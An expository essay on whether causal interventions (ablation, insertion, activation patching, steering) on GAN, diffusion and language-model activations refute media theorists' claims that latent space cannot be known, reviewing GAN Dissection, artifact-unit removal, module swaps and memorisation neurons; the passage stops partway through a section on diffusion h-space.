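# Do causal interventions on image and text generators show that their latent space can be known?

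## Latent space, the claim that it cannot be known, and how interventions test it

A generator is a trained neural network that produces images or text. It turns its input (random numbers, a written prompt, or both) into a picture or text by computing many intermediate numbers, and the space of values those numbers can take is usually called "latent space". Several writers in media theory and philosophy have said that people cannot perceive, imagine or access this space. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have changed the intermediate numbers by hand and observed how the picture or text changed. Whether these experiments count against the writers' claim depends on what "cannot be known" means and on what changing the numbers can establish.

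### What a generator computes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative values with zero. For example, if a unit has the weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. With the same weights, inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which the adjustment turns into 0. The number a unit passes on is its activation, which lasts for only one run. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed for every image or sentence the model produces. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing activations as the internal states that arise when the learned weights meet a specific input.

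Most experiments on image generators use one of two kinds of model, generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. In a GAN, two networks are trained against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. After training, the first network turns a list of random numbers, commonly about 512, into a picture in a single pass. A diffusion model starts from a grid of pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a prompt that a separate text model has converted into numbers. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that narrows the grid down to a small deepest layer and then widens it again. "Skip connections" run from the narrowing half directly to the widening half.

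Text generators work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines that vector layer by layer. Each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A final step converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

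Strictly speaking, latent space is the space of possible activations at a network's bottleneck, the layer where its data is most compressed. Schaerf illustrates this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, whose narrowest layer has three units. The activations of those units serve as coordinates, so every image becomes a point in a three-dimensional space. Likewise, a GAN's list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The term is also used more loosely for the activations of any layer.

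In practice, the two senses do not always apply to the same models. According to Schaerf, people who speak of latent space usually assume four things about it: that every point yields a plausible image (density), that neighbouring points yield similar images (smoothness), that distances match the similarities people see (organisation), and that moving the point changes the picture (relevance). The bottleneck of a GAN broadly meets these expectations, but no single place in a diffusion model does. The starting noise is dense but mainly affects the composition. The numbers that encode the prompt have a strong influence, yet a point midway between the encodings of a dog and of an astronomer on horseback produced the interior of a room. The nearest equivalent of a bottleneck is the deepest layer of the U-Net, called the h-space, but it holds new activations at every step, and the skip connections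 carry information around it. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, gives its usual size as 1,280 × 8 × 8, or 81,920 numbers, which is 160 times the 512 of a typical GAN. Text generators of the kind just described have no such bottleneck, so only the loose sense applies to them. A finding about "the latent space" of a GAN therefore does not automatically apply to diffusion models or text generators.

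### How writers have put the claim

In a 2024 contribution to the journal *October*, which Schaerf's later paper takes as its starting point, the media theorist Antonio Somaini defined latent space as an "unperceivable, unimaginable space" of many dimensions, in which training has encoded and compressed vast quantities of images and texts and positioned them according to how often they occur together. A space that cannot be perceived or imagined may still be known, and the rest of the definition describes this one in some detail. Somaini (2023), in *Algorithmic Images*, likewise calls latent space "abstract, unintuitive", but also explains that the content and form of a GAN image depend on the position of its point within that space. The article's most severe sentence is about a different kind of network, the kind that recognises objects in photographs. Somaini writes that understanding its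 inner workings is "extremely difficult if not impossible" and that such models "cannot be fully interpreted", which leaves open the possibility of interpreting them partially.

High-dimensional geometry gives the adjectives some backing. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, sets out several of its properties, of which concentration of measure is the easiest to state. Draw a vector x of n numbers at random, each one independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Its length ‖x‖ then obeys

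P( | ‖x‖ − √n | > ε√n ) ≤ 2e^(−cnε²),

where ε is any small fraction and c is a fixed positive constant. In words, the chance that the length misses √n by more than the fraction ε shrinks exponentially as n grows. In three dimensions random points lie at all sorts of distances from the centre. With 512 numbers nearly all of them lie at a distance of about 22.6, the square root of 512. Distances between points even out as well, until the farthest neighbour of a given point is barely farther away than the nearest. Nothing in the space people walk about in behaves like this. Levin, however, takes these properties from established mathematics, and goes on to describe the spaces that networks learn as structured and open to navigation. A space can defeat the imagination and still have properties that anyone with the right training can prove.

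In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms, which Fazi (2021) restates in *Beyond Human*. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state withholds the code. The second is technical illiteracy, when the code is available but most people cannot read it. The third is inherent in machine learning, a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Publishing the code would end the secrecy and teaching people to read it would end the illiteracy, but the mismatch would remain. Burrell claims that the two ways of working fit badly, not that a network's outputs lack causes that people could find. Fazi goes further and holds that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, but describes the models as inexpressible only "at present".

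More recent papers use stronger language, but most of them soften it within a page or two. In *Noosemia*, a study of why people attribute minds to chatbots, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) call the text these systems produce "strikingly intelligible yet causally inscrutable", which is the closest any phrase in this literature comes to denying causal knowledge. Yet they also write that the models' internal spaces are inaccessible "in large part", and that tracing the causal chain from input to output is "exceedingly difficult", not impossible. They distinguish a gap about *how* a response comes about, meaning the path through activations and weights, from a gap about *why*, meaning the motive behind it. In their view, a language model has no motive of its own, only regularities in its training data and the effects of optimisation. Experiments on activations can address only the gap about how.

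In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) describes meanings in latent space that are "inaccessible to the human agent", but adds that opacity is "not an ontological fatality". Boisnard argues that the weights and training data contain the biases in question, that someone could in principle deduce them, and that the obstacle is the amount of calculation required. Boisnard examined CLIP-type models, which match images to captions and do not generate anything themselves, although diffusion models often use one to encode the prompt.

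*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that language models, image generators and all other systems built on neural networks are "both in practice and in principle opaque". It denies that such systems are explainable, and is concerned with people who have to rely on machines they cannot predict. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes the philosophers Beisbart and Räz, who say the problem is that humans cannot follow the computations "within reasonable time". Horvath's *Latent-surrealism* (2026) says only that latent space gives results that even experienced programmers find hard to predict. A person who fails to predict a result may still explain it afterwards. *The Latent Space* (2026), a technical survey, calls the space "highly operable" in principle but concedes that reliable manipulation remains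 difficult in practice. None of these writers claims that outputs have no discoverable internal causes.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that latent space cannot be known might mean three different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The **strong claim** is that nobody can trace any output to internal causes. Because this is a universal denial, one good counterexample refutes it, such as an activation that has a definite and repeatable effect on the output when somebody changes it. The claim also fails without any experiment. Each layer computes its activations from what came before by a fixed rule, and the last layer computes the output. Given the same weights, input and random numbers, a second run on the same hardware and software will in principle repeat every step and produce the same picture or sentence. The activations and any sampling noise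 therefore determine the output. In a GAN the bottleneck alone determines it, as Schaerf notes, "up to some noise". In a U-Net with skip connections, it takes the activations of several layers together.

Tracing in this bare sense is therefore always possible, but it is not very useful. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as "structurally transparent" although their inner workings elude understanding. Every number can be inspected, but there are too many of them, and most mean nothing to a reader. To make one image in 50 steps, a diffusion model produces 50 × 81,920 = 4,096,000 activations in its h-space alone. Fazi similarly observes that a printout of the weighted connections in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, might count as a justification for a move, but few people would accept it as an explanation. The dispute is over whether the causes of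 an output are *compact*, so that a handful of units or a single direction produces most of the effect, and whether people can *name* them.

The **translation claim** accepts that causes exist and that researchers can find them, but denies that human concepts can capture them. Burrell's mismatch and Fazi's argument both lean toward this view. Evidence against it requires researchers to first label a component with an ordinary concept ("this unit is for trees"), then change the component and find that trees appear or disappear in images not used to choose the label, while the rest of each picture stays roughly the same. One such success shows that one component can be translated. How much more it shows depends on how broad the claim was meant to be. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes the philosophers Alvarado and Humphreys, who ask only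 whether *some* of a network's representations are "permanently unknowable". Any number of translated units would be compatible with that possibility.

According to the **completeness claim**, people can only ever account for part of what a model does. Humphreys's earlier definition of opacity, written with computer simulations in mind, fits this claim. Under that definition, a process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", so one unknowable relevant element is enough. Showing that a certain unit draws trees is not evidence against such a claim, and even a hundred such demonstrations would count only if they added up to a growing share of the whole. The claim would be weakened if the measured share kept rising as methods improved, with no sign of levelling off well short of the total.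 Low figures today would not prove the claim, since it is about what people can ever know.

### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest way to name some part of latent space is to look for agreement between activations and a concept, without changing anything. Boisnard did this with 301 artworks and three CLIP-type models. Each model encodes both pictures and phrases as vectors, so the difference between the vectors for two opposed phrases, such as "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged", gives an axis along which each artwork can be placed. SigLIP placed 59.4% of the works towards the engaged end, while OpenCLIP placed only 4% there. A "luminosity" axis, running from dark to bright, was no more dependable, because it tracked something other than the brightness of the image. OpenAI's version of CLIP ranked Joseph Kosuth's neon pieces among the brightest images in the collection,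 although the photographs show them against black and contain very few bright pixels. Boisnard's explanation is that the word "neon" in the training captions had tied such works to the idea of light.

Even where the label fits perfectly, the activation may carry information that the rest of the network never uses. A common observational tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to try to recover a fact, such as how many objects an image contains. If the probe succeeds, the fact is *decodable* at that point in the network, but it may not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows in a small, clean setting how far decodability and causal effect can diverge.

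Huang and Chang's network was a vision transformer, which recognises images and does not generate them. It cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector, also called a token, for each patch through 12 layers. It keeps one more vector, the CLS token, from which it derives its final answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles on a blank grid, until it made no errors on the training or test images. They then took pairs of images, such as one with two objects and one with a single object, and copied the activations of particular tokens from one run into the other. They also trained linear probes to recover the count from the same kinds of token.

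In the final layers, a probe on the tokens of object patches recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but copying those tokens from one run to the other had no effect, so the network was no longer using the information. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens only poorly. Yet when Huang and Chang took an object present in both images and copied its middle-layer token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2. A probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token had an effect only in the last layers.

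The pattern held over 20 image pairs, though all of them came from one trained model and a toy task. A poor probe score in the middle layers does not prove that the information was absent, because a linear probe finds only what a linear rule can extract. The copied tokens also did not transmit an exact count. In a three-object example, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The final-layer result matters more for the study of generators, because it shows that accurate tracking is not enough to establish a causal role. Activations that track "smile" or "Paris" with an accuracy above 90% do not necessarily put the smile in the picture or the word on the page. *The Latent Space* reports a related difficulty with models that reason in latent space, where researchers often cannot tell structured intermediate reasoning from representations that merely correlate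 with a correct answer.

### Types of intervention

An intervention tests the claim more directly. The researcher sets an activation to a chosen value during a run, lets the model compute the rest from there, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. Because the model is software, the researcher can keep the weights, prompt and random numbers the same, so the two runs differ only in the altered activation and its effects. Few experiments on living brains allow this much control.

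**Ablation** sets one or more units to zero. If a feature of the output then disappears, the network needed those units to produce it, at least in that run.

**Insertion** does the opposite by forcing units to a high value, often in a place where they would normally be inactive. If the feature appears, the units were enough to produce it, given the rest of the network's activity.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation at one layer and position with the value it took in another run, as Huang and Chang did with their tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run processes the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the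 answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Patching has the advantage of using a value the network actually produces, whereas zero or a very high number may never occur in ordinary use.

**Steering** adds a direction v to a layer's activations h during generation, giving h + αv, where the number α sets how hard to push. One of several ways to find v, which Schaerf describes for GANs, starts with a large set of points in latent space, each labelled by whether its image is, say, "mainly blue". A standard classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, and v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Adding v to any point should give a bluer image. The classifier establishes only a correlation between v and the labels, and adding v tests whether it changes the image as expected.

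An invented example shows how these procedures can disagree with correlation and with one another. Suppose that a generator makes pictures of parks and that trees fill 2,000 pixels in each picture that contains any. Units A and B are both active in every picture with trees and in no others, so a probe on either unit detects trees with 100% accuracy, and the correlations give no reason to favour one over the other. But all the weights that lead out of A are zero, so A has no effect on the picture, and B alone produces the trees. A second generator has no unit like A, but it has two units, B and C, either of which can produce all the trees without the other.

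| Generator | Units set to zero | Tree pixels left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 2,000 | 0% |
| One | B | 0 | 100% |
| Two | B | 2,000 | 0% |
| Two | C | 2,000 | 0% |
| Two | B and C | 0 | 100% |

In the first generator, ablation identifies B as the cause of the trees, which correlation could not do. In the second, anyone who ablates units one at a time will find that B scores 0%, as the idle unit A did, and may wrongly conclude that B has nothing to do with trees. Among ablations, only the joint one reveals that B and C back each other up. Insertion would also help. In a picture without trees, where B and C are both inactive, forcing B to a high value makes trees appear, while forcing A to a high value in the first generator does nothing. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a unit is a cause, but an effect of zero is much weaker evidence that it is not, because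 trained networks can contain such backups.

The example has few enough units to test in every combination, but real networks do not. Two units need three ablations, one for each unit alone and one for both together. A layer with 512 units has 512 single ablations, 130,816 possible pairs, and more than 22 million possible triples. Researchers have to choose which to try, and they usually choose the units that already correlate with something they can name.

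### Coverage

For that reason, even a long list of successful interventions does not show how much of a model researchers have explained. Coverage measures this as the share of a model's units, features, concepts or outputs for which researchers have tested a causal account and it has held. (Features are the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns to break activations into simpler parts.) Untested units do not count towards coverage, nor do units with plausible labels whose ablation had no effect.

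The same experiment can give very different figures for coverage, depending on whether coverage means the share of units, of listed kinds of object, or of image area. Suppose that researchers ablate each of the 500 units in a layer, check for effects on 25 kinds of object, and find 20 units that each control a different kind. Those 20 units are 4% of the layer, but they control 80% of the kinds of object on the list. If those 20 kinds fill 60% of the area of a typical image, then 60% is also a correct figure for coverage. A reader who sees only the 80% figure will get a very different impression from one who sees only the 4%.

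Concepts are the least reliable basis of the three, because the researchers choose which ones to list. They can easily list objects with common names and clear outlines, but may never include the way light falls across a room or whatever makes a paragraph coherent. Units can at least be counted, but covering a low share of them need not mean that much is missing, since some may do little and others may matter only in combination. Outputs are closest to what people want explained, but a generator can produce far more images or sentences than anyone could examine, so any figure for coverage of outputs depends on a sample and on whoever chose the prompts.

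## Switching units off and on in image GANs

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made the first systematic attempt to trace a GAN's pictures to units inside it. They studied Progressive GANs, which learn to make small, coarse pictures before larger ones. Each network was trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. Earlier researchers had varied a GAN's random input and watched the picture change. Bau and colleagues instead altered units in the layers between the input and the picture, so their findings concern latent space in the loose sense.

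### The generator as two functions

A generator G turns a random vector z into a picture x. Anyone can cut it in two at a chosen layer. A function h does all the work up to that layer, and a function f does the rest. If r stands for the layer's activations, then

r = h(z) and x = f(r) = f(h(z)) = G(z).

Since f makes the picture from r alone, r must contain enough information to determine whether the picture has a tree and where. Bau and colleagues therefore take it as certain that the layer contains this information, and ask how the layer encodes it. The information might be spread so evenly that no small group of units matters more to trees than any other. Or the trees might depend mainly on a small group of units, U. Only in the second case would the cause be small enough for a person to identify.

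A unit here is a channel, which repeats the same calculation at every position of a grid, so its activation in a given run is a small map, not a single number. Layer 4 of a Progressive GAN has 512 units on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 activations per picture. The finished picture is 256 × 256 pixels, so each grid cell corresponds roughly to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels.

### Matching units to objects

The method has two phases, and the first, which Bau and colleagues call dissection, changes nothing in the network. They generated pictures from random inputs and ran a segmentation network on them, a separate model that assigns each pixel to a kind of object. They then enlarged a unit's map to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the activation exceeded a threshold. The measure of agreement between the marked region and, say, the tables is intersection over union (IoU):

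IoU = (pixels in both the marked region and the tables) / (pixels in either),

with both counts averaged over many pictures. If a unit marks 30 pixels, the table covers 40 and the two share 20, the union is 50 and the IoU is 0.4. The threshold is the one that makes the marked region most informative about where the object is, and Bau and colleagues set it on separate pictures.

In a GAN for dining rooms, one unit in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures, even though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units in that layer that matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a GAN for living rooms, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas.

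To count as matching a concept, a unit had to have an IoU above 0.05 and agree with the segmentation network on more than 75% of pixels. Neither threshold is strict. Two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.05 when they share slightly less than a tenth of their area, and a unit can easily agree on most pixels when the object is small, because most of the picture lies outside both regions. But the coarse grid makes close matches difficult, so a low score does not always mean a poor label.

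Units that matched objects were common only in the middle layers. In the living-room GAN, almost no unit in the first convolutional layer matched an object, apart from two that loosely matched the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours. Someone who examined only the first layer or the last few would conclude that the network had hardly any units for objects.

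A match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, updated the method and showed how weak the correlation can be. In a GAN that generates kitchens, unit 314 matched parts of windows. They took 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without, and tried to distinguish the two groups using only the unit's peak activation. The best accuracy they report is 78.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units must also be able to produce windows.

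### Forcing units off and on

The second phase tests for causes. Bau and colleagues split the layer's activations into those of a set of units U, at chosen positions, and all the others, r_rest. They then computed two altered pictures from the same random input:

- with U ablated, x_a = f(0, r_rest);
- with U inserted, x_i = f(k, r_rest).

Here k is a fixed list of high values, one for each unit. It consists of the units' average activations at positions where the object in question occurs. The average causal effect of U on a class of object c compares the two pictures:

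δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

where s_c(x) records whether the segmentation network finds c at a given position in picture x, and E is the average over random inputs and positions. Dividing by the usual frequency of c makes rare and common objects comparable. For example, suppose that trees cover 20% of an ordinary picture, 5% after ablation and 60% after insertion. The difference is 55 percentage points, and dividing by 20% gives an effect of 2.75. The same 2.75 would result if ablation left the trees at 20% and insertion raised them to 75%, so the combined figure does not reveal whether the network needs the units. For that reason the share of pixels that ablation removes, which Bau and colleagues also report, is the more telling number.

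Most objects depended on several units at once, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead of searching through them, Bau and colleagues gave every unit u a dial α_u between 0 and 1. A dial at 0.3 removes 30% of the unit's activation in the ablation, and moves it 30% of the way to its value in k in the insertion. An optimiser then adjusted all 512 dials together to find

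α* = arg min ( −δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂ ).

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalises turning up many dials, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dial started at a value proportional to its unit's IoU with the object. After the optimisation, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 units with the highest values, so that the sets were the same size for every object class and network.

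### Which objects disappeared

In the GAN for conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units removed most of the people from 1,000 random pictures. Switching off two other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and for windows. Each set was fixed in advance and was the same for every picture, so the experimenters could not have tailored it to a few convenient cases. Switching off the units for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but seldom removed them entirely.

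The type of scene also mattered. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in GANs for five kinds of scene, choosing the units separately for each network. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms. Removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or turned into something that looked similar, such as a painting. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photograph contains it, as with chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms.

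That is a plausible guess, but the limit of 20 units could produce the same pattern. If a network has 65 units that match sofas, switching off 20 leaves at least 45 on. A failed ablation may mean that no compact group of units causes the object, or only that the group has more than 20 units. Testing larger sets would help decide between these explanations, but it could also damage the rest of the picture.

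In 2020 Bau and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on a GAN that generates churches. They used IoU alone to choose the 20 units of layer 4 that best matched trees, then switched them off in 10,000 random pictures. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings unchanged. It is better evidence about labels than the conference-room experiment, because these units were labelled by correlation before their effect was tested, whereas the optimiser in that experiment selected units for their effect on the object. This is close to the test needed for the translation claim, although the 20 units account for roughly half of the network's trees.

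When the units for trees were switched off, walls and windows appeared where a tree had hidden part of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it displays. But the later layers may have filled the gap only once the tree signal was gone, and the ablation cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Where a door can appear

Insertion gave the most surprising results. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 of the church GAN to fixed high values at one grid position, which changed 20 of the layer's 32,768 numbers. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, alignment and colour suited the surrounding wall. Doors were most likely to appear where there was already a window, and brickwork also worked well. In the sky or on a tree, the same values produced no door. The 2020 update repeated the insertion at every position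 in 10,000 pictures and found the same pattern.

Bau and colleagues traced the signal by measuring how much each later layer changed after an insertion. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In the final layers, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Something in the later layers therefore suppresses doors in unsuitable places, but Bau and colleagues could not say what it is or how it works.

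This limits what the label "door units" can mean. Activating these units strongly produces a door where the rest of the layer already represents a wall, but has no visible effect where it represents sky. An experimenter who tested them only in the sky would have concluded that they do nothing, and averaging over all positions would have hidden the difference. Intervening revealed this dependence on context, which correlations could not have shown because the network does not put doors in the sky on its own.

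### Units behind faulty pictures

GANs sometimes produce pictures with artifacts, which are obvious faults such as smears or distorted objects. For each unit in layer 4, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, in which the unit was most active. In about ten minutes they picked out 20 units whose pictures had noticeable artifacts. They then set those units to zero and measured the change in two ways.

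One was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for how closely a collection of generated pictures resembles a collection of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of numbers. If the lists have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ for the real pictures, and μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated ones, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower score is better, and 0 means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance. As the other measure, Bau and colleagues collected 20,000 human ratings of whether an altered picture looked more realistic than the original.

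| Units set to zero | FID | Altered picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Switching off 20 random units made no difference, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off. The scores come from 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the artifact units, so they measure how well the repair works on bad pictures, not on the network's typical output. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an extended abstract of the same work, gives different figures for this test but shows an equally clear contrast between artifact and random units: an FID of 52.87 before the repair, 32.11 after it and 52.27 with random units, and a preference of 79.0%.

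An automatic ranking could only partly replace the human inspection. When Bau and colleagues ranked units by the FID of the pictures that activated them most, only 10 of the 20 worst units were among the 20 that people had picked. Ablating the automatically chosen units also improved the pictures.

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, found another way to select them without human inspection. They used a portrait-generating version of StyleGAN2, a later type of GAN. They estimated how often each neuron was active across 30,000 random inputs, then switched off those active in at most 30% of pictures. Doing this in three early layers, one after another, lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6. Switching off random neurons in the same layers raised it to 178.0. When they instead switched off neurons that are active most of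 the time, the faces collapsed.

When Choi and colleagues altered only the earliest layer, ablating random neurons reduced the FID to 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 they obtained by targeting rarely active neurons. Their selection rule did better than random ablation in the other layers. Rarely active neurons contribute unusual details as well as faults, so ablating them can remove both. Raising the cut-off to 50% left pictures with only basic components.

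### How many units have a label

The experiments so far show that some groups of units have effects that people can describe. Bau and colleagues also measured how many individual units people can label. They showed people the pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room GAN, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for one or two words. Each unit received 5 to 9 descriptions. For 201 units, or 39%, at least half of the people used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

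The segmentation network also gave a confident label to 154 of those 201 units. Of these labels, 104 matched the word people had used, and most of the others were close, such as "curtain" for "window". A second group of people checked the 154 labels and accepted 149. In some of the rejected cases, people had seen only a unit's top 20 pictures, which showed mostly sofas, while across 1,000 pictures the unit responded mostly to ceilings. A label that fits a unit's strongest activations can therefore be wrong for most of the pictures the unit helps to make.

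People could name 47 units that the segmentation network could not. One of them responded to white bars along the top and bottom of the picture. These bars were not on the network's list of labels, which covered 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object to the list. The method could not find any concept outside it, which is one reason for the objection that researchers supply the concepts themselves.

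The 2020 update reports a lower figure. For layer 5 of the kitchen GAN, the layer with the widest range of matches, it lists 19 objects, 41 parts, 1 material and 6 colours with an IoU above 4%. If each entry stands for one unit, as the wording suggests, 67 of the 512 units match, or 13%. But the paper's equivalent figures for another network count concepts, and it notes that "oven" and "chair" each match many units, so the share of matched units could be higher. The update also used a different threshold, marking only the top 1% of each unit's activations. Neither 39% nor 13% can be assumed to hold for GANs in general.

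Both figures also depend on the segmentation network, which makes many mistakes. On its own test photographs, its average IoU was only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. It makes more mistakes on unrealistic pictures. In an older GAN for bedrooms, some units appeared to match "sky", "ground" and "building" until Bau and colleagues excluded units associated with the least realistic pictures. The same network scores the interventions, so an object that an ablation only distorts beyond recognition will count as removed.

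Bau and colleagues intervened on five sets of 20 units in the conference-room GAN, at most 100 of the 512 units in one layer. The account held only partly for tables and chairs. The clear successes (people, curtains and windows) involve at most 60 units, or 12% of the layer. Even for these, the experiment shows the combined effect of each set, not the contribution of each unit. This evidence refutes the strong claim but does not weaken the completeness claim.

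### Groups found without labels

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, 2018) looked for causal groups of units without using a list of objects. They generated two pictures from independent random inputs and copied the values of a group of channels from the second run into the first. This swap is activation patching applied to a group of channels. If the group forms a module, meaning a self-contained part of the network, the result should be a hybrid that has one aspect of the second picture and is otherwise like the first.

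To find the groups, they first swapped each channel on its own across many pairs of pictures. The average change at each pixel gave the channel an influence map:

IM(E) = E_z₁,z₂ | Y_swap(z₁, z₂) − Y(z₁) |,

where E on the left is the set of swapped channels, here just one, Y(z₁) is the original picture and Y_swap is the hybrid. They kept the most affected quarter of each map and sorted channels with similar maps into groups. The experimenters set the number of groups by hand. Three worked well for faces, because repeating the procedure on partly different data put more than 90% of the channels in the same group. With four groups the agreement dropped considerably.

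In a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new pictures, the three groups corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the face group put one person's features under another person's hair, with no visible seam. The same procedure also found three stable groups in a simple GAN, but they were harder to name. One group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including hair and background. The hybrids still looked good. This is mixed evidence for the translation claim, because the groups had distinct, repeatable effects that people could see and describe, but they did not follow the divisions people would normally make in a face.

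Besserve and colleagues also tested larger GANs. In a higher-resolution face model, they had to swap channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable change. Of the three groups of channels, one transferred hair and the other two transferred different combinations of facial features. In BigGAN, which makes pictures of a thousand kinds of object, swaps produced a teddy bear in a tree and a bird against another bird's background. The method groups channels by where in the picture they have an effect, so it suits closely cropped faces, where eyes and hair are always in about the same place. Kitchens would be a harder test because the oven can be anywhere.

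Besserve and colleagues warn that forcing a unit to an extreme value can produce artificial pictures. A swap avoids this because it uses values that the units have already taken. The combination with the other units may still be new, but in the face model the hybrids stayed close to ordinary output. The FID between hybrids and ordinary generated pictures was 3.6% to 9.7% of the FID between real and generated pictures. Researchers who study language models now take similar precautions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) sets a neuron not only to zero but also to its average value, its value on another prompt and its value on a prompt chosen for comparison.

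### Ablation beyond GANs

The 2020 update applied the same method to a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7%. The second test shows that the 20 units are nearly enough by themselves, which ablating tree or window units cannot show. This test has no simple equivalent in a generator, which needs its other units to draw the rest of the scene. *Network Bending*, a study of how artists can manipulate generators, mentions an adaptation of the method to music generation.

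Diffusion models have given mixed results. One success involves pictures that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, has memorised from its training data and reproduces from any starting noise. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, studied 500 prompts that produce such copies. They looked for neurons with unusually high activations in the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, and set these to zero until different starting noise gave clearly different pictures. They then switched neurons back on, layer by layer and one at a time, to discard any that had made no difference. Often only a few neurons remained, and in many cases just one. With those neurons off, the model produced varied pictures instead of the copy.

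A single neuron can hardly contain a whole photograph, and in Hintersdorf and colleagues' account, these neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the network carry out. Ablation alone cannot show whether a neuron triggers the copy or stores the photograph, because switching it off would stop the copy in either case.

Ordinary concepts have been harder to isolate. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, identified 23 neurons for the style of Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Setting them to zero removed the style but also damaged pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic portrait of a man. Mansi and colleagues suspect that the same neurons serve several concepts. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar result from removing weights instead of activations. Outside one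 type of layer, the weights that supported a concept also affected other concepts. Mansi and colleagues also switched off all 14 neurons they had found for dogs, but the model still drew dogs. They conclude that what the model needs to draw a dog is spread across the entire network.

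## Adding directions at the bottleneck of diffusion models

Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model has no compact list of numbers that determines the whole picture. Until 2022, nobody had shown that an ordinary trained diffusion model had activations where one could look for directions corresponding to attributes such as age or pose. Since then, the main candidate has been h-space, the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck across all denoising steps.

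### One step of denoising

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix photographs with random noise and have a network estimate the noise. If x_0 is the photograph and n the noise, the mixture at step t is

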